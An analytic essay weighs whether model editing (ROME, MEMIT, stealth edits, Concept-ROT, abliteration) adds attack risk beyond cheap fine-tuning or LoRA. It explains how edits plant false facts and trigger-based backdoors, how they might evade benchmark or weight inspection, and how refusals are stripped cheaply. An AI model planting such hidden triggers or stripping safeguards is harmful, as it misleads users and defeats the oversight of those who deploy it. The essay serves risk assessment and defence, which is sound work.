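# Whether Model Editing Is a Distinct Threat Beyond Cheap Fine-Tuning

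## How editing and fine-tuning change a model's weights

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes a small, chosen part of a trained language model's weights so that the model states a different fact or behaves differently on chosen inputs, usually without ordinary training. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and most current models have billions of them. Researchers developed editing to correct wrong or outdated facts, but it can also insert false ones. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they also warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model.

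The warning matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Anyone with a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples by gradient descent, the ordinary procedure that shifts each weight a little in whatever direction lowers the error. Fine-tuning is a general tool for changing weights, and it can install a false fact too. The question is therefore what editing's marginal risk is, which is the term writers on open models use for the risk a technique adds to what attackers could already do without it. To assess it, we first need to compare how the two techniques change a matrix of weights, and these changes are more similar than the techniques' names suggest.

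### A feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the usual type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Successive layers revise these vectors. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward network expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function that damps some and lets others through, and compresses the result back to 4,096 with a matrix called the down-projection. The model then adds this output to the token's vector.

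*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that this arrangement works as a memory. On that view, each of the 14,336 units has a key, which is the input pattern it responds to, and a value, which is the vector it adds to the output when that pattern is present. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, an article for the security company Synacktiv, gives an example: if a token's vector already encodes the company's name, a matching key can activate and the layer adds something like "cybersecurity".

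ROME uses a coarser version of the same idea. Meng and colleagues treat the whole list of 14,336 numbers entering the down-projection as one key, k, and the 4,096 numbers that come out as one value, v. The matrix W stores the pair if Wk = v. One matrix can store many pairs, at least approximately, and it stores them more accurately when their keys are less alike.

### ROME's rank-one update

ROME is one of the locate-then-edit methods, which find the layer where a model recalls a fact and compute a weight change there. To find the layer, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran each prompt normally, then with noise on the subject's name, then with the same noise but one internal state restored to its normal value. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.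 Restoring the state at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the outputs of feed-forward networks around that site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, so they chose to edit a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer.

Given the layer, ROME needs a key and a value. The key is the vector that reaches the down-projection when the model reads the last token of the subject, averaged over several random lead-ins so that it does not depend on one context. Finding the value takes more work. ROME searches by gradient descent for an output vector that would make the model predict the new answer, say Paris instead of Seattle, and penalises any vector that disturbs how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". The weights stay fixed during this search. Only afterwards does ROME change them, with a formula:

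W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the old down-projection and W′ is the edited one. Wk is the layer's old output for the subject, so v − Wk is the difference between the wanted output and the old one. C is a square matrix that records how the entries of ordinary keys vary together. It equals KKᵀ, where K is a matrix whose columns are the keys of existing memories, and Meng and colleagues estimate it once per layer from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k equals v exactly. L is a column and (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

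The formula solves a least-squares problem. Of all matrices that send k to v, it gives the one with the smallest total squared error on the existing pairs. How well this protects a particular pair depends on how much its key overlaps with k, as an example with two dimensions instead of thousands shows. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that every key comes back unchanged before the edit, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then L = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends k to (0, 1). It still sends the key (0, 1) to itself, because that key is orthogonal to k. But it sends the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with k, to (0, 1.4).

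This fully explains specificity, the degree to which a change leaves unrelated outputs as they were. For any other key x, the edit moves the output by L times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx. The output stays the same when this number is zero and moves further as the number grows. The number depends on how much two vectors overlap, not on whether x and k are related in meaning. But subjects of the same sort tend to have overlapping vectors, so an edit to one physicist is most likely to affect outputs about other physicists.

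The matrix C can change which keys an edit damages. Suppose that in ordinary text the two entries of a key tend to rise and fall together, so that C has 1s on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The same edit now moves (0.6, 0.8) only as far as (0.4, 1.0), because such keys are common and the formula weighs them heavily. But (0, 1), which the edit left unchanged before, now becomes (0.5, 0.5). Real layers have 14,336 dimensions and much more room, but the edit still protects frequent keys at the expense of rare ones.

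A ROME edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle," so changing both takes two edits.

### MEMIT, AlphaEdit and other kinds of editor

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It stacks the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the corresponding gaps v − Wk in a matrix R, and computes one change for the lot:

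Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is C multiplied by a weight that sets how much old memories count against new ones. MEMIT then spreads the work over several layers, the fourth to the ninth in the case of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, and differ in that ROME forces the new pair to hold exactly while MEMIT settles for a small squared error. There is a consequence for the shape of the change. Its rank can be as high as the number of facts in the batch, so a MEMIT edit of thousands of facts need not be low-rank at all.

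*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the soft protection that C gives with a hard constraint. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and builds a projection matrix P with PK₀ = 0. It then restricts the weight change to the form ΔP, which leaves the outputs for all the collected keys unchanged, since (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. In the toy case, an exact edit that protected (0.6, 0.8) in this way would leave the output for that key unchanged but move the output for (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). The real method also penalises the size of the change, so the edited output may fall short of v. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the projection weakens an edit most when the edit's own key lies largely in the protected directions.

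The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Keys from real text point in nearly every direction to some extent, so Fang and colleagues have to treat nearly empty directions as empty, using an eigenvalue cutoff of 10⁻². *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that protected memories shift under AlphaEdit, that the shift grows as edits accumulate, and that it often exceeds MEMIT's. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the original editing scores and found that they were stable up to 3,000 successive edits but decayed after about 5,000. These problems are a serious limitation for anyone who wants to keep a model up to date by editing, but they matter much less to an attacker who wants to insert one false fact.

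Memory-based editors keep new facts in an outside store or in the prompt, and have the model consult them when a question seems relevant. Hypernetwork editors train an auxiliary neural network to predict how the main model's weights should change for a given new fact. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that editing poses serious safety risks, surveyed the published attacks and found that they most often used ROME and a prompt-based editor called IKE. Among editors that alter weights, the security argument is therefore mainly about the locate-then-edit family, which includes ROME.

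### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The person doing it supplies examples and measures the error, which is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the desired text. They then compute the gradient, which lists how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, and training takes many steps.

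Fine-tuning resembles editing because the gradient for one token at one weight matrix is the error at the matrix's output (a column) times the key at its input (a row), so one step on one token is a rank-one change. In the toy case the match is exact. A single gradient step of size one on half the squared error between Wk and v turns W into W + (v − Wk)kᵀ, which is ROME's formula when C is the identity and k has length one. ROME adds the factor C⁻¹, which steers the change away from common keys, and a target v computed beforehand. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such target inside the network, only the text that the model should produce. It also updates all the matrices at once over many tokens and steps, and the sum of these rank-one changes to a matrix is generally not rank one.

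It can still be low-rank by design. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 14,336 columns. The number r, called the rank, is usually small. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. Gradient descent then adjusts only A and B. After training, the user can keep A and B in a small separate file (an adapter) or merge them into the model by replacing W with W + BA. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

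A merged rank-one LoRA and a ROME edit are therefore the same kind of mathematical object, a column times a row added to a weight matrix. They differ in how the column and row are found and in how widely the change applies. ROME computes the row from the model's activations and the statistics of Wikipedia text, solves for the column, and changes one matrix in one layer. People usually train LoRA on a set of examples and apply it to matrices in every layer, but an attacker could train a rank-one LoRA on a single down-projection. Anyone who argues that editing is dangerous because it changes so little of the model has to account for that option.

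### Numbers chosen, entries changed, compute spent

Claims that one technique makes a "smaller" change than the other can refer to different quantities. The down-projection in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 58.7 million, roughly 0.7% of the model. A rank-one change to it can be specified by one column of 4,096 numbers and one row of 14,336, or 18,432 numbers in total. A rank-16 LoRA of the same matrix needs sixteen of each, or 294,912 numbers.

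| Change to one 4,096 × 14,336 matrix | Numbers that define it | Entries it can alter | How somebody finds the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 58,720,256 | 58,720,256 | Gradient descent on examples |
| Rank-16 LoRA, merged | 294,912 | 58,720,256 | Gradient descent on examples |
| Rank-one edit (ROME) | 18,432 | 58,720,256 | A formula, after a gradient search for the value v |

The number of values that define a change measures how compactly it can be written down. By that measure, the edit is sixteen times smaller than the LoRA and about 3,000 times smaller than full fine-tuning of the same matrix. The editor freely chooses fewer than 18,432 values, because the subject and C determine the row, and only the 4,096 values of v are found by search.

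Unless the column or the row contains zeros, the edit changes all 58.7 million entries in the matrix, and so does the LoRA. The LoRA changes more of the model when it is also applied to other layers. Rank-16 LoRAs on the down-projections of all 32 layers would require training about 9.4 million numbers, equal to 0.12% of the model, and once merged could change nearly 1.9 billion entries, or 23% of the model.

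Youssef and colleagues run into this difficulty in a table comparing the techniques. The table lists ROME as modifying up to 1% of the original parameters, and LoRA as modifying none while adding about 1%. The LoRA figure is correct for an adapter kept in its own file, but not for one merged into the model. Anyone passing off a changed model as an ordinary one would presumably merge the adapter.

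Neither count measures the compute spent. Hu and colleagues reduced the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 about 10,000-fold, but training sped up by only 25% because each example still has to pass through the entire frozen model, and the error signal still has to pass back through it. Memory use fell more, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. ROME's formula takes little compute to evaluate once its inputs are known, but the search for v also sends prompts forward through the model and error signals back. The matrix C for a layer of this size has 14,336 × 14,336 entries, over 205 million, and somebody must estimate it from text and invert it before the first edit, though only once for each layer. Editing may well take less compute than fine-tuning for a single fact, but the figure of 18,432 is not evidence of that.

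### How researchers score an edit

Papers on model editing often report three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model favours the new answer on the prompt used to make the edit. Generalization is the same measure on rewordings of that prompt. Specificity is the share of prompts about other subjects on which the model still favours the correct answer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate them with a model edited to answer that Michael Jordan plays baseball. The model should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and should still answer that Kobe Bryant plays basketball.

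Scoring methods make some results look better or worse than they are. On CounterFact, the data set of false facts released with ROME, an edit counts as effective if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. On zsRE, an older question-answering set, the new answer must be the model's top choice. But zsRE tests specificity on unrelated facts drawn at random, and Meng and colleagues found that this test barely detects damage, which falls mostly on subjects similar to the edited one. Unedited models also score below 100% on specificity. Fang and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B starts at 89.5% on CounterFact and drops to 67.9% after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, so the edits lower its score by about 22 points, not 32.

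Efficacy and specificity should be read together, because it is easy to score well on either one alone. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J on one false statement at a time, efficacy reached 100%, but specificity fell to 10.3%, from 83.0% for the unedited model. With ROME, specificity was 78.9%. Fine-tuning was a weak baseline here, though, because it trained on the new statement alone, with no other examples to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

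### Backdoors and the two kinds of attacker

Attack studies use editing to insert backdoors as well as false facts. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It fits easily into the key-value picture, because the trigger supplies the key and the value leads to whatever the attacker wants the model to do. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications, where an applicant has arranged for the model to approve any application containing certain words. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, which corresponds roughly to efficacy. The counterpart of specificity is the requirement that the model behave normally on every input without the trigger.

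How much that requirement matters depends on the attacker. A misusing user changes a model for his own use, for instance to get answers that the original would refuse to give. He has nobody to deceive, so he does not care whether an inspector could detect the change to the weights. Side effects matter to him only insofar as they make the model worse at his task.

A malicious distributor changes a model and passes it to others who believe it is sound. Youssef and colleagues imagine one who publishes a model for summarising news and says it was fine-tuned on a large news collection. The model may be better at summaries, but it also contains edits that tilt its users towards a political view, and model-sharing platforms do not check whether the claimed training accounts for all of the changes. This attacker needs to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour and keep the change from being noticed.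 He may also need the change to last through any further training by recipients. Any advantage that editing has in precision or concealment therefore matters far more to him than to a user who misuses a model himself.

An attacker can also fine-tune the model, as the fictional distributor in the news example has already done. Trodet rules this out by assuming an attacker who can download and modify the weights but cannot afford a large fine-tuning run. This hypothetical attacker wants a mid-sized open model to produce insecure code whenever a trigger appears. Editing is plainly the natural tool under that assumption, so how much his example matters depends on how many real attackers are in that position.

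## The case that editing adds a risk of its own

In 2023 the company Mithril Security put a doctored language model on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they used ROME to change a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. They imagine a school that builds a history tutor on this model. The tutor answers most questions correctly, so neither the school nor the students have much reason to suspect the answer about the moon.

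To show that a platform's checks would miss the change, Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on a standard benchmark, ToxiGen, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic statements about minority groups, and nobody would expect inserting a falsehood about the moon landing to affect that. The result is evidence that the edit did no broad damage, but not that the edited model would pass a test of factual knowledge. Their argument still holds, because the attacker picks the fact and no benchmark covers every fact.

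The practical effect was small. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh, who was also Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that most of them probably knew about the backdoor. Mithril also had a tool to sell for certifying which data and code a model came from. A Hugging Face spokeswoman described the framing as an advertisement, though she agreed that provenance is a key issue. The demonstration still became a standard reference, and MITRE added it as a case study to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

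Huynh and Hardouin blame missing provenance, meaning that nobody who downloads a set of weights can tell what produced them. The same is true of a fine-tuned model, and Huynh and Hardouin did not try to plant the same falsehood by fine-tuning. In PoisonGPT, editing made the change easy and apparently narrow, and later writers have built on those two points.

### What makes editing attractive to an attacker

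Youssef and colleagues give the fullest general version of the argument in a 2025 position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They argue that editing is accessible because free libraries such as EasyEdit let people with little programming experience apply several methods to many models. Most methods need only one example per fact and little computing time. They also argue that editing is effective. ROME, for example, scored 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for generalization on GPT-2 XL with the zsRE questions. They call editing stealthy because an edit preserves unrelated knowledge and the model's general abilities.

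This definition of stealth covers only outputs, but an inspector could also examine the weights, where a change that hardly affects the outputs might still stand out. Even for outputs, the evidence is mixed. Youssef and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used ROME to write one unethical answer into a model, which then gave more unethical answers on other topics as well. A misusing user who wants to break a model's safety training would welcome that, but for a malicious distributor it would be an unwanted side effect. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for malicious editing, also calls these attacks difficult to detect. Yet in its test of ROME on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, success on the planted answers rose from 22% to 99% while locality, its measure of specificity, was only about 42%. An older editor that barely changed the model's answers scored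 96% on locality.

The position paper's remaining arguments concern the people and institutions around the model. Platforms do not verify what uploaders claim to have done, and an attacker can publish an altered model under a name close to the original's. Users tend to trust fluent text, and they will probably blame any falsehood they notice on the ordinary unreliability of language models, an innocent explanation that most malware lacks. Youssef and colleagues add that regulators and AI companies have mostly focused on risks from training and its data, though they credit the EU's AI Act with recognising deliberate alteration.

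Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about narrowness in *Stealth edits to large language models*. They criticise ROME and MEMIT because a linear edit disturbs the model's internal vectors for every input, if only slightly. This is the overlap problem in the ROME formula. Their own method rewrites one unit of a feed-forward network so that its key responds to the internal vector of one chosen prompt and its value leads to the attacker's answer. A nonlinear function between the key and value suppresses weak matches, so other prompts should get the same answers as before. The attacker can also randomise the trigger, for instance by slightly corrupting an ordinary prompt, and Sutton and colleagues derive a bound on the probability that any fixed test prompt will activate it.

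They conclude that anyone who uses a language model has to trust everyone who has had access to its weights, and they list re-distributors, disgruntled employees and malware as possible attackers. An attack could do more harm when the model runs code or has access to a database. If a hidden trigger made the model delete data, its owners might mistake the incident for a hallucination.

In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2024) make edits that respond to a whole theme, such as computer science or ancient civilizations, rather than a particular word. They replace the word's key with a vector that represents the theme, which they can obtain by averaging the model's activations over prompts on that theme. Their edited models answered harmful questions that they would otherwise refuse, but only when the theme was present, and the method needed as few as five poisoned examples.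 Grimes and colleagues believe that fine-tuning lacks the control over weights to target concepts this precisely. If they are right, editing lets attackers do something that fine-tuning cannot, in addition to needing fewer resources. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues likewise call editing "a new type of safety threat".

### Who is exposed

Youssef and colleagues divide the people a maliciously edited model could affect into four groups and rate each group for vulnerability, likelihood of attack and impact.

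| Group | Who they are | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM creators | Organisations that train models from scratch | Low | High | High |
| LLM finetuners | Developers who adapt existing models to a field | Low | High | Medium |
| Direct users | People who run open-weight models themselves or through an API, such as some journalists | Medium | High | Medium |
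| Indirect users | People who encounter a model's output, often without knowing it | High | High | Medium |

Creators know their models well, so an outsider is unlikely to fool them, and the main danger is an employee. An attack on creators has a high impact because everyone else builds on their work, and because an attacker can damage their reputation by republishing an altered version of a model. Indirect users, by contrast, may have no way to inspect the model at all. A reader of a news article cannot check which model the journalist used, and may pass on a planted falsehood.

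The ratings are based on reasoning about each group's skills and resources rather than on recorded attacks, and they don't help set priorities because the likelihood is high for every group. They also have little to do with editing, since a falsehood planted by fine-tuning would reach the same people by the same route. The table supports the claim that tampered open-weight models are dangerous, but few critics of the editing argument would deny that.

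### Three objections and the comparison they leave out

One of the three objections Youssef and colleagues answer is that editing makes models unusable. Some single ROME edits have caused a model to collapse, and long sequences of edits with ROME or MEMIT make it forget earlier edits and eventually much else. They reply that researchers have fixed the collapses by correcting ROME's implementation, and that editors outside the locate-then-edit family seem to be free of most side effects. The point about ROME is convincing for an attacker who wants to plant one fact, since he can also test the model and discard a failed attempt before anyone sees it. The other editors help him less, because some of them work through the prompt or an external store, and someone who only publishes weights cannot rely on either.

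Another objection is that few people use open-weight models, since most of the public relies on services such as ChatGPT. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations often prefer models they can run themselves, and that employees could tamper with proprietary ones. The objection has also become weaker over time. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) puts the number of open-weight text-generation models on Hugging Face at over 395,000 as of August 2026. The figure counts uploads, not users, but it gives an idea of how much a platform would have to check.

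The third objection that Youssef and colleagues consider is that editing introduces no novel risk, because ordinary language models already contain biases, produce misinformation and may have backdoors. On this view, editing only amplifies problems that users should expect anyway. They reply that the harm can be "more targeted and severe compared to unedited LLMs". Many methods for finding bias and misinformation look for systematic patterns, and a model with one planted falsehood may not show any.

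That is a good answer to the objection as stated. But a critic who has fine-tuning in mind would compare the edited model with one fine-tuned to contain the same falsehood, rather than with an unedited model. The fine-tuned model may not show a systematic pattern either, and the reply does not cover this case.

The paper does compare editing with fine-tuning elsewhere, mostly in its background section, where Youssef and colleagues conclude that editing needs less data, adds no parameters or delay when the model runs, and changes so few weights that the change is hard to detect. But a merged LoRA adds no delay either, and a ROME edit can alter every entry of the matrix it touches. When discussing performance, they also say that fine-tuning tends to overfit and erase other knowledge. Yang (2026) disputes this in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, attributing those problems to how earlier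 studies set up fine-tuning.

So the paper contains the points needed to answer the central objection but never combines them into an answer. Youssef and colleagues propose that platforms verify that a published model really results from the training its uploader describes, and they say this should cover fine-tuning and adapters as well as edits. The proposal is sensible, but it would be equally sensible if model editing did not exist, so it doesn't answer the objection either.

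### The attacker who cannot train

One way to close the gap is to assume that fine-tuning is unavailable. Trodet does this in his Synacktiv article of October 2025, where the attacker cannot retrain the model or fine-tune it on massive data. The attacker wants to plant a trigger in a model of 7 to 12 billion parameters and release the model through a model hub or a third-party fine-tuning service. The trigger should work reliably with as small a change to the weights as possible, and planting it should not change the model's score on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests.

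Most attackers probably could not retrain such a model, but planting one behaviour does not require massive data, and the threat model does not address a small LoRA run on a few hundred examples. Mao and colleagues also omit this option when they assume an attacker without access to "full model retraining". An attacker who can run ROME on a model of this size already has hardware that can hold the model and run backpropagation through it, which is most of what a small LoRA run would need. An attacker who does distribute the model through his own fine-tuning service can also fine-tune it.

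Grimes and colleagues make a similar assumption. They say that existing attacks are too inefficient to be practical for many adversaries, and cite a study that used about 100 million tokens to fine-tune a backdoor into a model. The researchers in that study were testing whether backdoors survive safety training and had no particular reason to limit the data, so the figure is little evidence of how little would be enough. More recent work suggests that much smaller amounts of poisoned data can work. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoned AI! 250 Malicious Documents Are Enough to Compromise an LLM* (2025) describes an experiment by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Safety Institute and others in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish at a trigger phrase. The behaviour was crude, and someone still had to pay for the training, but the result counts against Trodet's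 remark that backdoors made by fine-tuning require lots of poisoned data.

The assumption that an attacker cannot train the model fits some attackers better. A disgruntled employee might have access to a company's private weights for an hour and be unable to start a training run without colleagues noticing. Malware on a user's computer is similarly limited, but if the victim runs a public model, the attacker can fine-tune a copy in advance and have the malware merge the resulting adapter. The assumption is therefore most plausible when the weights are secret and access is brief, which is not the case for someone who downloads an open-weight model and publishes a variant.

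Trodet also mentions a real case on Hugging Face in which attackers hid a program in a model file. When someone loaded the file, the program opened a remote connection. This is evidence that people do use model hubs to attack others, but these attackers used ordinary malware and did not need to alter what the model had learned.

### The argument for the malicious distributor

Trodet's second reason for avoiding fine-tuning is better. He calls fine-tuning a "blunt tool" that tends to overfit or to affect other behaviour. This objection would apply even to an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the argument need not assume that the attacker cannot train the model.

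Suppose a malicious distributor has already fine-tuned a model to make it good enough that people want it, and now wants to add one falsehood or one trigger. A company considering the model will run benchmarks on it, a platform may scan it, and a security team may compare its weights with those of the unmodified original. Each side effect makes it more likely that one of them will notice something. If editing can produce the same behaviour as fine-tuning with fewer side effects, or leave less trace in the weights, the distributor has a reason to use it however cheap fine-tuning becomes. In this scenario, editing supplements fine-tuning, and the distributor can use both on the same model.

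The argument is coherent, but it depends on facts about editing that PoisonGPT and the position paper do not establish. Editing would have to be more precise than a fine-tune that includes ordinary examples to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. It would also have to be harder to detect, which could depend on whether a defender tests the model's outputs or inspects its weights. A distributor gains little from an edit that passes every benchmark if a simple comparison with the reference model exposes it.

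Lower cost would add to the risk only if the saving brought in new attackers or let one attacker alter many more models. The planted behaviour also has to persist, because recipients often train a model further or convert it to a more compact format before using it. It does not have to last longer than a fine-tuned behaviour would, but if these changes usually remove it, precision and concealment are of no use to the attacker.

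## The case that fine-tuning already gives attackers what they need

Anyone who can edit an open-weight model can also fine-tune it. A sceptic can therefore argue that editing adds risk only if it beats fine-tuning on something that matters to some attacker, such as cost, precision or concealment. An attacker who could get the same result from either technique with the same effort is no more dangerous for having both.

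Critics of the editing literature do not appear to have published this argument, so it is partly a reconstruction from what researchers choose to test. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight models to estimate the worst that attackers could do with them, and did not try any form of editing. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) puts fine-tuning and direct tampering with weights under one heading, "model modification". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that users can remove safeguards through "fine-tuning or other modifications", and treat these as one kind of threat. These choices make sense if fine-tuning is close to the most an attacker can do. But researchers may simply not have considered malicious editing, which Youssef and colleagues call "an overlooked issue in AI safety", and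 in that case their choices are not evidence that they rejected it as a separate threat.

### A sum over attackers

Let Eᵢ be what an attack that uses editing is worth to attacker i, and Fᵢ what an attack that uses only fine-tuning is worth to him. Both values are net of his costs and the risk of discovery, and either is zero if he can't make the attack or would not bother. He picks the better option, so the value that editing adds is

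Σᵢ [max(Eᵢ, Fᵢ) − Fᵢ]

where the sum runs over all attackers. A term is zero whenever fine-tuning is at least as good for that attacker, and otherwise it equals Eᵢ − Fᵢ. An attack that combines the two techniques counts under Eᵢ, which covers the distributor who fine-tunes a model to make it useful and then edits in a falsehood.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Attacker | Editing (E) | Fine-tuning (F) | Added by editing |
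|---|---|---|---|
| User who wants a model without refusals | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Distributor who wants to hide one falsehood | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Employee with an hour's access to secret weights | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Attacker who can reach only the training data | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Editing adds 8 for these attackers. That figure is separate from editing's total value to them, which is 21, and from the difference of 1 between that total and fine-tuning's value of 20. Demonstrations such as PoisonGPT are evidence only about E, so even impressive ones can't establish the value in the last column.

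The result is sensitive to F and to the number of attackers. If the distributor learned to fine-tune without side effects, raising his F from 4 to 7, the total would drop to 5. Suppose instead that there were 1,000 users like the one in the first row, and editing were slightly more convenient for each of them, worth 10.01 rather than 9. Together they would add 10, more than the distributor and the employee combined.

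Editing can be useful to attackers without increasing the harm they do, though. If it saves an attacker an hour, but he would otherwise have made the same model and used it in the same way, his victims are no worse off.

### What it costs to remove safety training

Research in 2023 showed that attackers can cheaply remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Qi and colleagues weakened models' refusals with a few adversarial examples and found that even harmless training data could weaken them. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B. Lermen and colleagues did the same to the 70-billion-parameter version, using LoRA and less than $200 of computing.

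Later work on newer models gives similar or lower figures. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is a set of programs for measuring what a model can do once its safeguards are removed. It includes a fine-tuning set of just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Tests with the toolkit covered several ways of removing safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Dangerous capabilities grew substantially after removal, and the gap between models with and without safeguards widened with size. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), the safety training took about ten hours on eight GPUs and the harmful fine-tuning took about three minutes.

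*Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against such attacks, reports that harmful fine-tuning of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, the longest run would cost about $7. An attacker could instead start with a model that has had no instruction training and teach it to follow instructions, leaving out the safety training, but published examples of such training took 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, roughly 270 to 1,400 times as much as the longest fine-tuning run.

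By these figures, fine-tuning a model of this size takes about two hours, so even an instantaneous edit would save an attacker only that much computing time. It might still save the attacker effort or the need to learn how to fine-tune.

The sceptical argument would weaken if developers found a way to make fine-tuning hard. A defence that blocked training but not editing would lower F and leave E unchanged, so editing would matter more. Developers have not found such a defence so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, with each attack's settings tuned to each model. A form of fine-tuning called jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe attack, and the defences largely failed. Casper and colleagues go further and expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and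 that practical defences can only make the attack more laborious.

### The same result without training

Abliteration can also remove a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without any training. It is model editing in the broad sense, but it changes a general behaviour instead of a single fact and is not a locate-then-edit method.

Such models have become common. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cites research by NCITE, a US counterterrorism centre, which found that abliterated models outnumber those whose guardrails people removed in other ways. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, a total that includes both fine-tuned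 and edited models. After a free tool automated the edit in late 2025, new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. In early 2026, 54% of new originals were made with that tool.

This counts against the view that fine-tuning leaves misusers nothing to gain from editing. Many people who could have fine-tuned a model evidently preferred to edit it. Others might never have tried without the tool. The number of people or groups publishing uncensored models rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055 after it appeared. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a test in which the Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. For these users, E does seem to exceed F because editing is more convenient.

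The second route may still have added little harm. Once one person has published an uncensored copy of a popular model, anyone else can download it without using either technique. 10a Labs found that other users repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, mostly in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers, so copies remain available even if a platform removes the original. Uncensored models were also plentiful before the tool existed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, made by various methods, among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each.

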